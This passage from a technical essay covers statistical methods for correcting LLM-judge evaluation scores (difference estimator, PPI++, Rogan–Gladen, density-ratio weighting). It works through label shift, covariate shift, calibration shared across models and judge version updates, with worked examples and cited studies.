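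The difference estimator applies the March correction and gives 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The true value is 0.50, so the correction replaces a 10-point overestimate with a 10-point underestimate. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct value, (0.60 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.50.

With constant sensitivity and specificity, the bias of the difference estimator is

bias = (1 − Youden's index) × (accuracy in the calibration sample − accuracy in the pool)

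This judge detects only 60 percent of the improvement, and the difference estimator adds only that part, so it misses 10 of the 25 points. PPI++ misses more because it gives the judge less weight. The best weight for the March data is about 0.45, which raises the estimate from 25 percent to only 32 percent.

Lee and colleagues list what must stay constant for each method to work. One of these methods, conditional calibration, measures the share of correct answers among the judge's passes and among its fails, then applies those shares to the passes and fails in the pool. In March the shares were 50 percent and 4.5 percent, so the estimate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.045, or 32 percent. This matches the PPI++ estimate because the two methods are the same for a yes/no judge and a very large pool.

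| Method | What must match between calibration sample and pool | Estimate (truth: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | Nothing, but the judge's errors must cancel within the pool | 60% |
| Expert labels only | Share of correct answers | 25% |
| Difference estimator | Mean residual | 40% |
| Conditional calibration | Share of correct answers among passes and among fails | 32% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 50% |

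Lee and colleagues also simulated label shift with this judge. They fixed accuracy in the pool at 50 percent and varied accuracy in the calibration sample from 25 to 75 percent, using 1,000 pool answers and 200 calibration answers in each of 10,000 repetitions. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimator remained unbiased across this range. When calibration accuracy is 25 or 75 percent, the formulas imply a bias of 25 points for labels alone, 10 points for the difference estimator and 16 to 18 points for conditional calibration.

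The simulation holds sensitivity and specificity constant, so it cannot show whether they are constant in practice. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that evaluators commonly use the same judge and prompt on both datasets. That keeps the judge's response to any particular answer the same, but specificity is an average over all the wrong answers, so it changes when the kinds of mistakes change. An improved chatbot may stop making crude mistakes but still make subtle ones, which would lower the judge's specificity. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or prompt type could break the assumption.

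Rogan–Gladen can also fail where other methods succeed. In the first worked example, experts passed 82 percent of the answers that the judge passed and 18 percent of those that it failed. If those shares also hold in the pool, where the judge pass rate is 68 percent, the true accuracy is 61 percent. If the engineers mark 100 of the judge's passes and 100 of its fails without correcting for this choice, conditional calibration still gives 61 percent, but the difference estimator gives 68 percent and Rogan–Gladen gives 78 percent. The even split changes the apparent sensitivity and specificity, but not the share of correct answers among passes or among fails.

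Rogan–Gladen extends to judges that assign grades, using a table of how often the judge assigns each grade to answers of each true grade instead of two error rates. Lee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated papers with six review grades. The judge gave "weak accept" to about 312 papers when 250 deserved it. The correction reduced this to about 265, but the standard error was five times as large. The table grows with the square of the number of grades, so rare grades may need merging.

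Label shift is harder to correct when labels are continuous, such as quality ratings with decimals. A direct correction requires knowing how much more common each label value is in the pool than in the calibration population, but the pool has no labels. Lee, Ma and Zhao start with a guess at these ratios, use it to get a consistent estimate, and then repeat the procedure to make the estimate more precise. Their method still requires every label value that occurs in the pool to also occur in the calibration population.

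### When the mix of answers changes

Now suppose that half of all answers are correct, whatever their length, but the judge is worse at spotting mistakes in long ones. Short answers made up 80 percent of the calibration sample and make up 20 percent of the pool:

| | Short answers | Long answers | Calibration sample | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
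| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Judge's pass rate | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Mean residual | 0 | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.16 |

Rogan–Gladen uses a specificity of 0.82, but the specificity in the pool is 0.58, so it gives (0.66 + 0.82 − 1)/0.72, or 67%. The difference estimator gives 0.66 − 0.04, or 62%. With 200 labels, the difference estimator's 95% interval is about ±5 points, so the interval would almost never contain the true value of 50%. Both corrections do worse than the labels alone, which give 50% because accuracy happens not to depend on length.

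The company can fix this by stratifying by length, which means computing the mean residual separately for short and long answers and weighting each mean by that group's share of the pool. This gives 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (−0.20) = −0.16, and the corrected score is 50 percent. The interval widens to about ± 13 points, because only 40 of the 200 labels are for long answers, which now make up most of the pool. If the company had labelled 160 long answers and 40 short ones, the interval would be about ± 7 points. A company that expects its users to receive longer answers in future would benefit from labelling more long answers now.

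Lee and colleagues suggest stratifying Rogan–Gladen in the same way. In this example it also gives 50 percent, and it would still be correct even if the accuracy within each length changed. But it estimates the specificity for long answers from about 20 wrong ones and divides by an index of 0.4. The interval is about ± 26 points, so protecting against both kinds of shift doubles the width.

### Weighting by the density ratio

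If topic, language and customer type matter as well as length, many combinations will contain no labels at all, and stratification breaks down. Density-ratio weighting can handle many features at once. The density ratio w(x) is how common answers with features x are in the pool, divided by how common they are in the calibration sample. Here it is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for short answers and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for long ones. The estimator becomes

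estimate = mean S in the pool + weighted mean of (Y − S) in the calibration sample, with weights w(x)

and gives 50 percent, the same as stratification.

With many features, the company has to estimate the ratio. It can train a classifier to tell calibration answers from pool answers, using equal numbers of each. In the length example, a good classifier would give a long answer a 20 percent chance of coming from the calibration sample, which implies a ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Ying and colleagues point out that the original PPI paper covered covariate shift only where the analyst knew the ratio. Their estimators are doubly robust, so they can still work when the ratio is wrong if the prediction of the missing labels is right.

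Weighting widens the interval. Ying and colleagues' formula for the lowest achievable variance squares the density ratio, so a few large weights can dominate the result. In the example, the average squared ratio is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25. If residuals varied equally among short and long answers, the 200 labels would give only as much precision as 200/3.25, or about 62, labels drawn from the pool.

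The right weights also depend on which answers the claim covers. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, distinguish claims about the unlabelled data, the labelled data, and both together. Suppose the calibration sample has 160 short and 40 long answers, and the September pool has 2,000 short and 8,000 long ones:

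- For a claim about the September pool, each label gets the inverse odds of being labelled as its weight: 2,000/160 = 12.5 for a short answer and 8,000/40 = 200 for a long one. The second weight is 16 times the first, as with density ratios of 0.25 and 4.
- A claim about all 10,200 answers uses the inverse probability instead, which is 2,160/160 = 13.5 for short answers and 8,040/40 = 201 for long ones.
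- The labels need no weights if the claim is about the kind of answers in the calibration sample. The judge's scores on the pool can still narrow the interval.

The choice makes little difference here, but it matters when the company has labelled a large share of its data.

All three versions assume that labels are missing at random. They also need overlap, which means that the chance of being labelled can't be too close to 0 or 1 for any kind of answer. If the chatbot began answering in Spanish in June, the March labels contain no Spanish answers and the density ratio for those answers is infinite. The company then has to label some Spanish answers or leave them out of its claim.

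Zou and colleagues tested their method under covariate shift in 2,500 simulations of 50,000 items each. They tried five predictors as the judge, from an ideal one to random noise, and coverage was close to nominal for all five. Even with random noise, the estimated mean was no less precise than with weighted labels alone, because the method tunes how much it relies on the predictor, much as PPI++ does. The test was easy, though, because every item had between a 20 and an 80 percent chance of getting a label, and the researchers knew these chances exactly. The weights therefore ran only from 1.25 to 5, and each simulation had at least about 10,000 labels. The result confirms the theory but does not show how the method would perform with 200 labels and an estimated ratio. The paper also extends the method to estimated chances, provided the model for them is good enough, such as a correctly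 specified parametric model.

Weighting can also increase the error if the company misjudges the kind of shift. In the label-shift example, the judge's pass rate rose from 45 to 60 percent. An analyst might treat the judge's score as another feature and reweight the March labels to match the new pass rate. This would move the difference estimator's result from 40 to 32 percent, further from the true 50 percent.

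### What a comparison without new labels can reveal

Before trusting an old calibration, the company can compare everything it has recorded about the two sets of answers. Ying and colleagues split the covariate-shift assumption into two parts. The first is that answers with the same features receive the same distribution of judge scores in both sets, which the company can test with this comparison. The second is that among answers with the same features and the same score, the same share is correct in both sets. Testing this part requires expert labels from the unlabelled pool.

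In the length example, the overall pass rate rises from 54 to 66 percent, but the rate for short answers stays at 50 percent and the rate for long ones stays at 70 percent. The change in length fully accounts for the rise, so stratifying by length is a sensible correction. If the pass rate for long answers had also changed, the company would know that length did not fully explain the difference.

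Detecting a change in the judge's scores doesn't show what caused it. In the label-shift example, the pass rate rose from 45 to 60 percent because accuracy doubled. It would also have risen to 60 percent if accuracy had stayed at 25 percent and specificity had fallen from 0.7 to 0.5, because the judge would then pass 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 of the answers. The March labels and September scores would be the same in both cases. Each estimate in the table of methods, from 25 to 60 percent, is correct under some assumption about what stayed constant, and the data can't show which assumption is right.

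A comparison may also miss a real change. Suppose the judge's sensitivity stays at 0.9, but accuracy falls from 60 to 50 percent and specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.58. The judge passes 66 percent of answers both before and after. If topics and lengths haven't changed either, the two sets look identical, and every correction based on the old labels still gives 60 percent. Collecting more unlabelled answers would not help, because the change is in how scores relate to labels.

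Even a change that shifts the judge's pass rate can be hard to detect with a small calibration sample. With 200 answers, the margin of error on the pass rate is about 7 points. For a judge with an index of 0.6, a 10-point change in accuracy moves the pass rate by only 6 points, so a standard test would miss it more than half the time. The company can detect much smaller changes by comparing the September pool with the whole March pool, not just the labelled sample. With 10,000 judge scores on each side, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.4 points. The comparison needs no new expert work, provided that the same judge scored both pools.

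### Evidence that error rates change

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether safety judges, which decide whether a model's output is harmful, are equally accurate on different kinds of output. A positive here means "harmful" rather than "correct". The researchers took 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and used five types of attack on four open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They rated 2,370 outputs for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and hired raters for another 4,272. A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired raters' assignments, they agreed with 95 percent of the verdicts on whether an output was harmful.

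The study compared four published safety judges with these labels. It used 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of attack and model, so that the effects of the two could be separated. On requests with no adversarial changes, HarmBench's own judge correctly classified 45 percent of outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Another judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, depending on the type of attack. AUROC is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful output a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

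Accuracy also varied with content. The judges averaged 70 percent on the 41 requests easiest to judge and 57 percent on all 100 (elsewhere the paper gives 53 percent). Some of that gap is probably luck, because the researchers chose the 41 requests by the judges' accuracy on the same outputs.

With differences this large, a Rogan–Gladen correction calibrated on one model's outputs can get the direction of a change wrong when applied to another's. When half the outputs are harmful, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so Youden's index is twice the accuracy minus 1. This gives 0.16 for the Gemma outputs and −0.10 for the Llama outputs. If the share of Llama outputs that are harmful rose by 10 points, the share the judge flags would fall by 1 point. A correction calibrated on the Gemma outputs would divide that by 0.16 and give a fall of about 6 points in the harmful share.

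The share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful also varied, although conditional calibration requires it to stay constant. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by that attack's share.

The gap between 45 and 58 percent is less certain than it looks. Each combination of attack and model had about 137 outputs on average, so the standard error of the gap is about 6 points, and the pair was chosen to illustrate the paper's argument. More seriously, people labelled only outputs that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the accuracy figures are probably much lower than they would be for all outputs. The labels also can't be used to estimate how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed.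 The paper gives two conflicting figures for how many of the labelled outputs were harmful, 1,437 of 6,642 (about 22 percent) and 78 percent.

Attacks also produce stranger text than customers' questions do, so a support chatbot's judge may be much more stable from one version to the next. Still, using the same judge on both sets doesn't guarantee the same error rates. Adding a second judge is a weak check, because on several requests the four safety judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Error rates may also differ between models when one calibration is used for several of them.

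A new random sample from the September pool avoids the problem, and it may cost less than expected. In the label-shift example, 100 new labels and the difference estimator would give an interval of about ± 8.5 points, with no assumption about what had changed since March. Rogan–Gladen with the 200 old labels would give about ± 9.2 points, and only if sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same. (A company can also use new labels to test the old calibration, which a later section covers.)

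## Comparing several models with one set of expert labels

Suppose the company is considering replacing the model behind its chatbot. Its engineers have labelled 200 answers from the current model, A, and none from the candidate, B. The judge can score 10,000 answers from each. One shortcut is to estimate the judge's error rates from A's labelled answers and use them to correct both models' scores. Experts would then not need to label answers from B or any later candidate.

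The shortcut suits Rogan–Gladen better than PPI. If the judge's chance of passing an answer depends only on whether the answer is correct, the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, so expert labels on model A's answers are enough. Lee and colleagues' result on label shift relies on the same assumption. Even under this assumption, the mean residual changes with a model's accuracy, so PPI normally needs labels on each model's answers.

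If the company applied A's mean residual to both models anyway, it would add the same number to both scores, and the gap between them would remain the raw gap. Fiedler shows that PPI++ can share labels correctly only if it uses Rogan–Gladen's multiple, 1 divided by Youden's index. Writing p for the judge's pass rate and J for its index, the estimated gap is then

gap between B and A = (p_B − p_A) / J

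As long as the index is positive, the corrected gap has the same sign as the raw gap, so shared calibration can make a lead look larger but can't change which model is ahead.

### A worse model that appears to win

Suppose A is right 60 percent of the time and B 65 percent. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8 on A's answers. B's answers have an unfamiliar layout, so the judge marks more of the correct ones wrong, and its sensitivity on B is only 0.7.

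| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Judge's pass rate | 0.56 | 0.525 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on A | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | 0.60 | 0.65 |

For B, the shared calculation gives (0.525 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6 ≈ 0.54. B is 5 points better than A but appears almost 6 points worse. With 10,000 scored answers from each model and 200 labels from A, the 95% interval for the difference (B minus A) runs from about −8.4 to −3.3 points. Because this interval excludes zero, the company would conclude that B is significantly worse and keep A, the worse model.

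### How a weak judge multiplies the error

If the judge treated B's answers as it treats A's, Rogan–Gladen would return B's true accuracy, θ_B. Write Δq1 for the judge's sensitivity on B minus its sensitivity on A, and Δq0 for the same difference in specificity. These differences change B's pass rate by θ_B × Δq1 − (1 − θ_B) × Δq0. Rogan–Gladen divides the pass rate by the index estimated on A, so it divides this unwanted change too:

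error in B's score = (θ_B × Δq1 − (1 − θ_B) × Δq0) / J_A

In the example, the error is 0.65 × (−0.1)/0.6, or −10.8 points. The same drop in sensitivity would produce an error of −22 points if the index on A were 0.3, and −65 points if it were 0.1.

If the judge is better at recognising both correct and wrong answers from B, the two terms have opposite signs and partly cancel. If it is more lenient towards B, it passes more correct answers and more wrong ones, so the terms have the same sign and add up. Suppose its sensitivity on B is 0.85 and its specificity is 0.75. The index is 0.6, the same as for A, so comparing the two indices would not reveal that B's score is 8.3 points too high.

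Some judges appear to favour models from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families of open-weight models compare answers from the same four families. Across 9,312 judgments, each family's judge supported its own family's answers more than the other three judges did, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. The effect did not shrink when the researchers accounted for human preferences on a subset of the answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

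### Fiedler's simulations

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models with a true gap of 5 points. In the first set of runs, the judge's index was always 0.05 higher on one model than on the other, while its overall quality varied. The shared Rogan–Gladen intervals had too little coverage even with a moderately good judge, and coverage fell further with weaker judges. In the second set, the index on model A stayed at 0.3 while the index on model B rose. When the two indices differed by 0.3, shared Rogan–Gladen had a larger bias and lower coverage than the raw judge scores.

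Calibrating Rogan–Gladen separately on each model removed much of the bias but gave high variance. PPI++ with labels from each model performed best, with coverage near 95 percent at every level of judge quality.

These simulations may understate the danger of sharing expert labels across models. Fiedler's simulated judge has equal sensitivity and specificity, so when it is more accurate on one model's answers, it is more accurate on both the correct and the incorrect ones, and the two terms of the error partly cancel. They would not cancel in this way with a lenient judge.

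### Two models on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler also compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. The answer key served as the expert labels, so the true accuracy gap between the models was known. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer.

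A random third of the questions served for calibration: 430 in mathematics and 239 in biology. Shared Rogan–Gladen used the labels for Qwen 2.5's answers only, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma 3 a candidate with no labels. These are the judges' indices on each model, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Subject and judge | Index on Gemma 3 | Index on Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
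| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.397 (0.297 to 0.494) | 0.516 (0.418 to 0.612) | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.642 (0.551 to 0.728) | 0.671 (0.582 to 0.759) | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.094 (−0.056 to 0.247) | 0.382 (0.276 to 0.494) | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.181 (0.027 to 0.340) | 0.528 (0.415 to 0.639) | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |

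The next table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points. The first PPI++ row uses the same total number of labels as shared Rogan–Gladen, split between the two models. The second PPI++ row and separate Rogan–Gladen each use twice as many.

| Method | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
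| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared Rogan–Gladen | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate Rogan–Gladen | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, same labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
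| PPI++, twice the labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was better than Qwen 2.5, but both judges scored it well below Qwen 2.5, and shared calibration roughly doubled or tripled the deficit. The formula predicts this increase. Dividing Mistral Large's raw gap of −12.7 by its index on Qwen 2.5, 0.382, gives about −33. Most of the error comes from a difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 99 percent of Qwen 2.5's correct answers in the calibration set but only 75 percent of Gemma 3's. Bias towards models from the judge's own family can't explain this, since Gemma 4 also graded Gemma 3 too harshly.

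The mathematics results are more worrying in one respect, because the problem was not clearly visible in the indices. Both intervals for the difference in index include zero, yet shared calibration gave Qwen 2.5 a significant lead when the models were practically tied. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma 3's estimated accuracy was about 7 points too low, and Fiedler's version of the error formula accounts for about 5 of those points.

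In engineering, one of two further subjects, the two terms add up. Mistral Large had a specificity of 0.64 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5's, but its sensitivity was slightly higher on Gemma 3's. The interval for the difference in index included zero, but the interval for the difference in specificity did not. Shared Rogan–Gladen estimated Gemma 3's lead at 20.8 points, when the true lead was 1.2. An evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity, specificity and the index, and Fiedler recommends reporting all three.

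PPI++ found the right winner in biology but overestimated its lead, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. Fiedler takes this as a warning about very poor judges. An unlucky split of the questions probably explains much of the error. The published error rates imply that Gemma 3 got 193 of the 239 calibration questions right and Qwen 2.5 got 163, a gap of 12.6 points, compared with 4.8 on the test questions. PPI++ relies mainly on the calibration labels when a judge is this poor. All four estimates also use the same labels, so the three misses aren't independent.

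The judges' task may have made them look worse than they would in ordinary use. A model can choose the right letter after incomplete reasoning, and a judge that sees only the reasoning may reasonably mark the answer wrong. The case study shows that judges' error rates can differ greatly between two models of similar accuracy, but it covers only two models and a few subjects, so it can't show how often this happens.

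### When the ranking survives

A company choosing between models may not care whether their scores are right, as long as the better model ranks first. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows when a judge's raw scores are enough for this. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every model, the gap between two models' raw scores is the true gap multiplied by Youden's index. If the company knows that the index is positive, it can rank the models without expert labels. The ranking will be correct, apart from sampling error, even though both scores may be wrong.

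If the error rates differ, the raw gap has a second part:

raw gap = J_A × (θ_B − θ_A) + θ_B × Δq1 − (1 − θ_B) × Δq0

The judge keeps the models in the correct order if the first part outweighs the rest. In the worked example, the first part is +3 points and the rest is −6.5, so B loses. B would have to be right more than 72 percent of the time, 12 points more often than A, for the judge to rank it first. An uneven judge can therefore still rank models correctly when they differ greatly, but often can't when they are close. Awuni and colleagues found an average same-family advantage of 6.7 points, which was larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the AlpacaEval top ten they examined.

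A correct ranking of models is not evidence that their scores are correct, or the reverse. On MMLU-Pro's law questions, Mistral Large passed 72 percent of Gemma 3's answers and 70 percent of Qwen 2.5's, although only 33 and 31 percent were correct. Gemma 3's raw lead of 2.5 points was close to its true lead of 2.6 only by luck, because a judge with an index below 0.2 and the same error rates on both models would have shown a lead of about half a point. Shared Rogan–Gladen correction increased the estimated lead to 12.6 points.

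Lee and colleagues report that their correction improved the ranking of six models on Chatbot Arena in cases where raw judge scores had distorted it. They must have used different error rates for different models, since applying the same error rates to every model could not have changed the order.

### The case for sharing, and its hidden cost

Sharing one set of expert labels is attractive when new models appear faster than experts can label their answers. If the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, one good calibration set works for every model, even if the models differ widely in accuracy. Sharing also makes better use of the labels, because the company can spend its whole labeling budget on measuring the judge's two error rates.

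A weaker assumption may be enough. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, developed a method called ANCHOR for ranking a new model that no human has yet compared with others. Votes on older models give each of them a score, θ. The method then assumes that the log-odds of a judge preferring model i to model j are

c × (θ_i − θ_j) + a bias that depends on features of the two answers

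Here c measures how strongly the judge responds to differences that people care about. The features can include length and formatting. ANCHOR learns c and the bias from older models and applies them to the new one. The new model's answers can be longer or formatted differently, as long as the old data contains similar answers. On Chatbot Arena, ANCHOR estimated scores and ranks more accurately than the competing methods.

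This is the best case for sharing, but the method still assumes that the judge does not favour any model beyond what the recorded features capture. A judge that favours models from its own family for reasons those features miss would violate this assumption. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes to reduce such biases by recalibrating a judge for many groups of answers at once, including groups defined by model family.

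Fiedler replies that sharing saves less than promised, because an evaluator can't check whether error rates match without labels from each model. The check also takes many labels. In the reversal example, 200 labels from each model would reveal the difference in index only about one time in five, and the difference in sensitivity less than half the time. Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence for sharing. Fiedler suggests that a team can share calibration in later evaluations once it has established that a judge is stable across a particular set of models, but a newly released model isn't in that set.

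### Labelling the same questions for both models

Once the company has labels from both models, it can use them to correct the comparison directly:

gap = raw gap + mean of (B's residual − A's residual) over the labelled questions

In the reversal example, A's mean residual is +0.04 and B's is +0.125, so the correction adds 8.5 points to the raw gap of −3.5 and recovers A's true lead of 5 points. But the interval is wider. If the company split its 200 labels evenly between independent samples of the two models' answers, PPI++ would estimate the gap to within about ±11 points, compared with ±2.6 for shared Rogan–Gladen. The company would then correctly conclude that 200 labels can't separate the models.

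Pairing reduces the number of labels needed. If both models answer the same questions and the experts mark both answers to each labelled question, some of the variation comes from the questions themselves and cancels in the difference. If the errors of the two PPI++ estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would shrink from ± 11 to ± 8 points. Reaching ± 5 points would then take about 255 questions with both answers marked, or 510 labels, roughly half the number of labels needed without pairing.

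The judge's scores on the unlabelled questions should be paired too. For shared Rogan–Gladen, Fiedler derives the approximate variance

Var(S_B − S_A)/(N × J²) + (p_B − p_A)² × (variance of the estimated index)/J⁴

Pairing reduces the first term when the judge tends to pass or fail both answers to a question. It doesn't remove bias, so in the reversal example, a correlation of 0.5 would narrow the interval around the wrong estimate from ±2.6 to ±2.0 points. An evaluator who uses the bootstrap should resample whole questions, keeping both models' answers together.

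*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested paired labelling on comparisons between prompts. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, then received follow-up prompts that either neutrally asked them to reconsider or pressured them. An automatic scorer marked which replies made unsupported claims. In a balanced check of 288 replies, its F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, was a respectable 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 percent across six prompts. With only 48 replies per prompt, a statistical test could not rule out equal rates.

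Crayton then obtained labels for 300 matched pairs of replies. According to the automatic scorer, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over the neutral prompt. Based on the labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points higher, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. Because the labels came from another language model, this gap measures the difference between two automatic raters and doesn't show how far either was from human judgment.

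For a second prompt, which also insisted that the invented thing existed, the matched labels gave an increase of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. Crayton also corrected the scorer's result with Rogan–Gladen, using error rates estimated separately for each prompt from the 48 replies. This gave an increase of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

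## Keeping the judge constant during a study

So far the judge has stayed the same while the answers, the users or the evaluated model changed. But most teams use a judge from a provider that regularly replaces its models, and many edit the judge's prompt during a study. Either change creates a new judge, and residuals from the old judge can't correct the new one's scores.

### What counts as a new judge

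A team has a new judge whenever the same answers would get systematically different scores. This can happen when the team switches to another model or when a provider alters a model that it already serves. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, further reinforcement learning, distillation, quantization (storing the model's weights less precisely) and changes to the system prompt. The team can also create a new judge by editing the prompt or rubric, or by changing the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. A prompt edit that fixes a known mistake may also spoil cases that the judge used to handle well (*PromptOps*, 2026).

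Only some model names point to a fixed version. Google switches names such as gemini-flash-latest to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, every full model ID refers to fixed weights, but short aliases for some older models, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, point to the most recent dated version. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* recommends using dated versions in production, because even versions within one model family can produce different results.

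Providers eventually retire fixed model versions. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the retired model fail, and it acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing studies. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It gave only three months' notice that GPT-4o mini, one of the judges in the Chatbot Arena study by Chen and colleagues, would shut down on January 14, 2027. A team that ran its judge at temperature 0 also can't keep that setting if it moves to one of Anthropic's newer models, which accept only the default temperature.

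Even a pinned judge isn't perfectly constant. Anthropic warns that changes to its request routing, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour under an unchanged model ID. Scores also vary randomly between runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same items, at temperature 0 and with a constant model version. The flip rate was about 5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on two benchmarks and 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one of them. If random flips like these are equally common in the calibration sample and the pool, they widen the interval around a corrected estimate but don't bias the estimate, whereas a lasting shift in the scores does bias it.

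### Old residuals with new scores

In the first worked example, experts passed 60 percent of the labelled answers and the judge passed 66 percent. To exclude chance variation, suppose this judge would also pass exactly 66 percent of the pool, not 68. The provider then updates the model, and the new judge's pass rate is 5 percentage points higher on both sets.

| What the team does | Mean score in the pool | Mean residual | Corrected score |
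|---|---|---|---|
| Scores everything with the old judge | 0.66 | −0.06 | 0.60 |
| Scores the pool with the new judge, keeps the old residuals | 0.71 | −0.06 | 0.65 |
| Keeps the old residuals, but the update comes halfway through the pool | 0.685 | −0.06 | 0.625 |
| Scores the pool and the labelled answers with the new judge | 0.71 | −0.11 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the whole shift ends up in the corrected score. The 95% interval is still about ±5.9 points, and a bias of 5 points would lower its coverage to about 62%. Nothing in the data would look wrong, because the interval's width depends on how much the old residuals vary.

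The last row needs no new expert work. The experts' verdicts don't depend on which judge the team uses, so the team can reuse them with a new judge. It can't reuse the old judge's scores, so it needs the full text of every labelled answer, with the question and any context the judge sees, to score the answers again. For 200 answers this takes 200 judge calls.

The judge update halfway through the run biases the corrected score in the table because the team scored the labelled answers before the update and reused those scores. The update causes no bias if the labelled answers are a random part of the pool and the team takes their scores from the same run as the other answers' scores. About half of the labelled answers then have scores from the new judge, so the mean residual is about −0.085 and the corrected score is 0.685 − 0.085 = 0.60. The identity from the first section requires only that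 each answer have one score, used in both the pool average and the residual, so the scores can come from two judges.

Comparisons between models are more vulnerable to a judge update. Suppose models A and B are both right 60 percent of the time. The team scores A's 10,000 answers on Monday, the judge is updated on Tuesday, and the team scores B's 10,000 answers on Wednesday. A gets 0.66 and B gets 0.71. The 95% interval for the gap is about 5 ± 1.3 points, so B appears significantly better. Expert labels on both models' answers won't help if the team scored all the labelled answers on Monday, because the residuals then measure only the old judge's errors. If the team corrects A with residuals from the old judge and B with residuals from the new one, both models come out at 0.60. Scoring the two models' answers in a shuffled order would also have removed the false gap, provided the new judge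 treats both models' answers alike, because the update would then have raised both averages equally.

### How updates change scores

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. They used 48 anchors, chosen to include clearly sound and clearly flawed proposals, and a larger pool. Many people expect newer judges to be stricter, but the results did not follow that rule:

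- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation on both sets.
- Gemma 4's average on the pool was close to Gemma 3's, but only because two changes offset each other. It was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the pool the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each proposal. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread. On code reviews the same model had no such problem.

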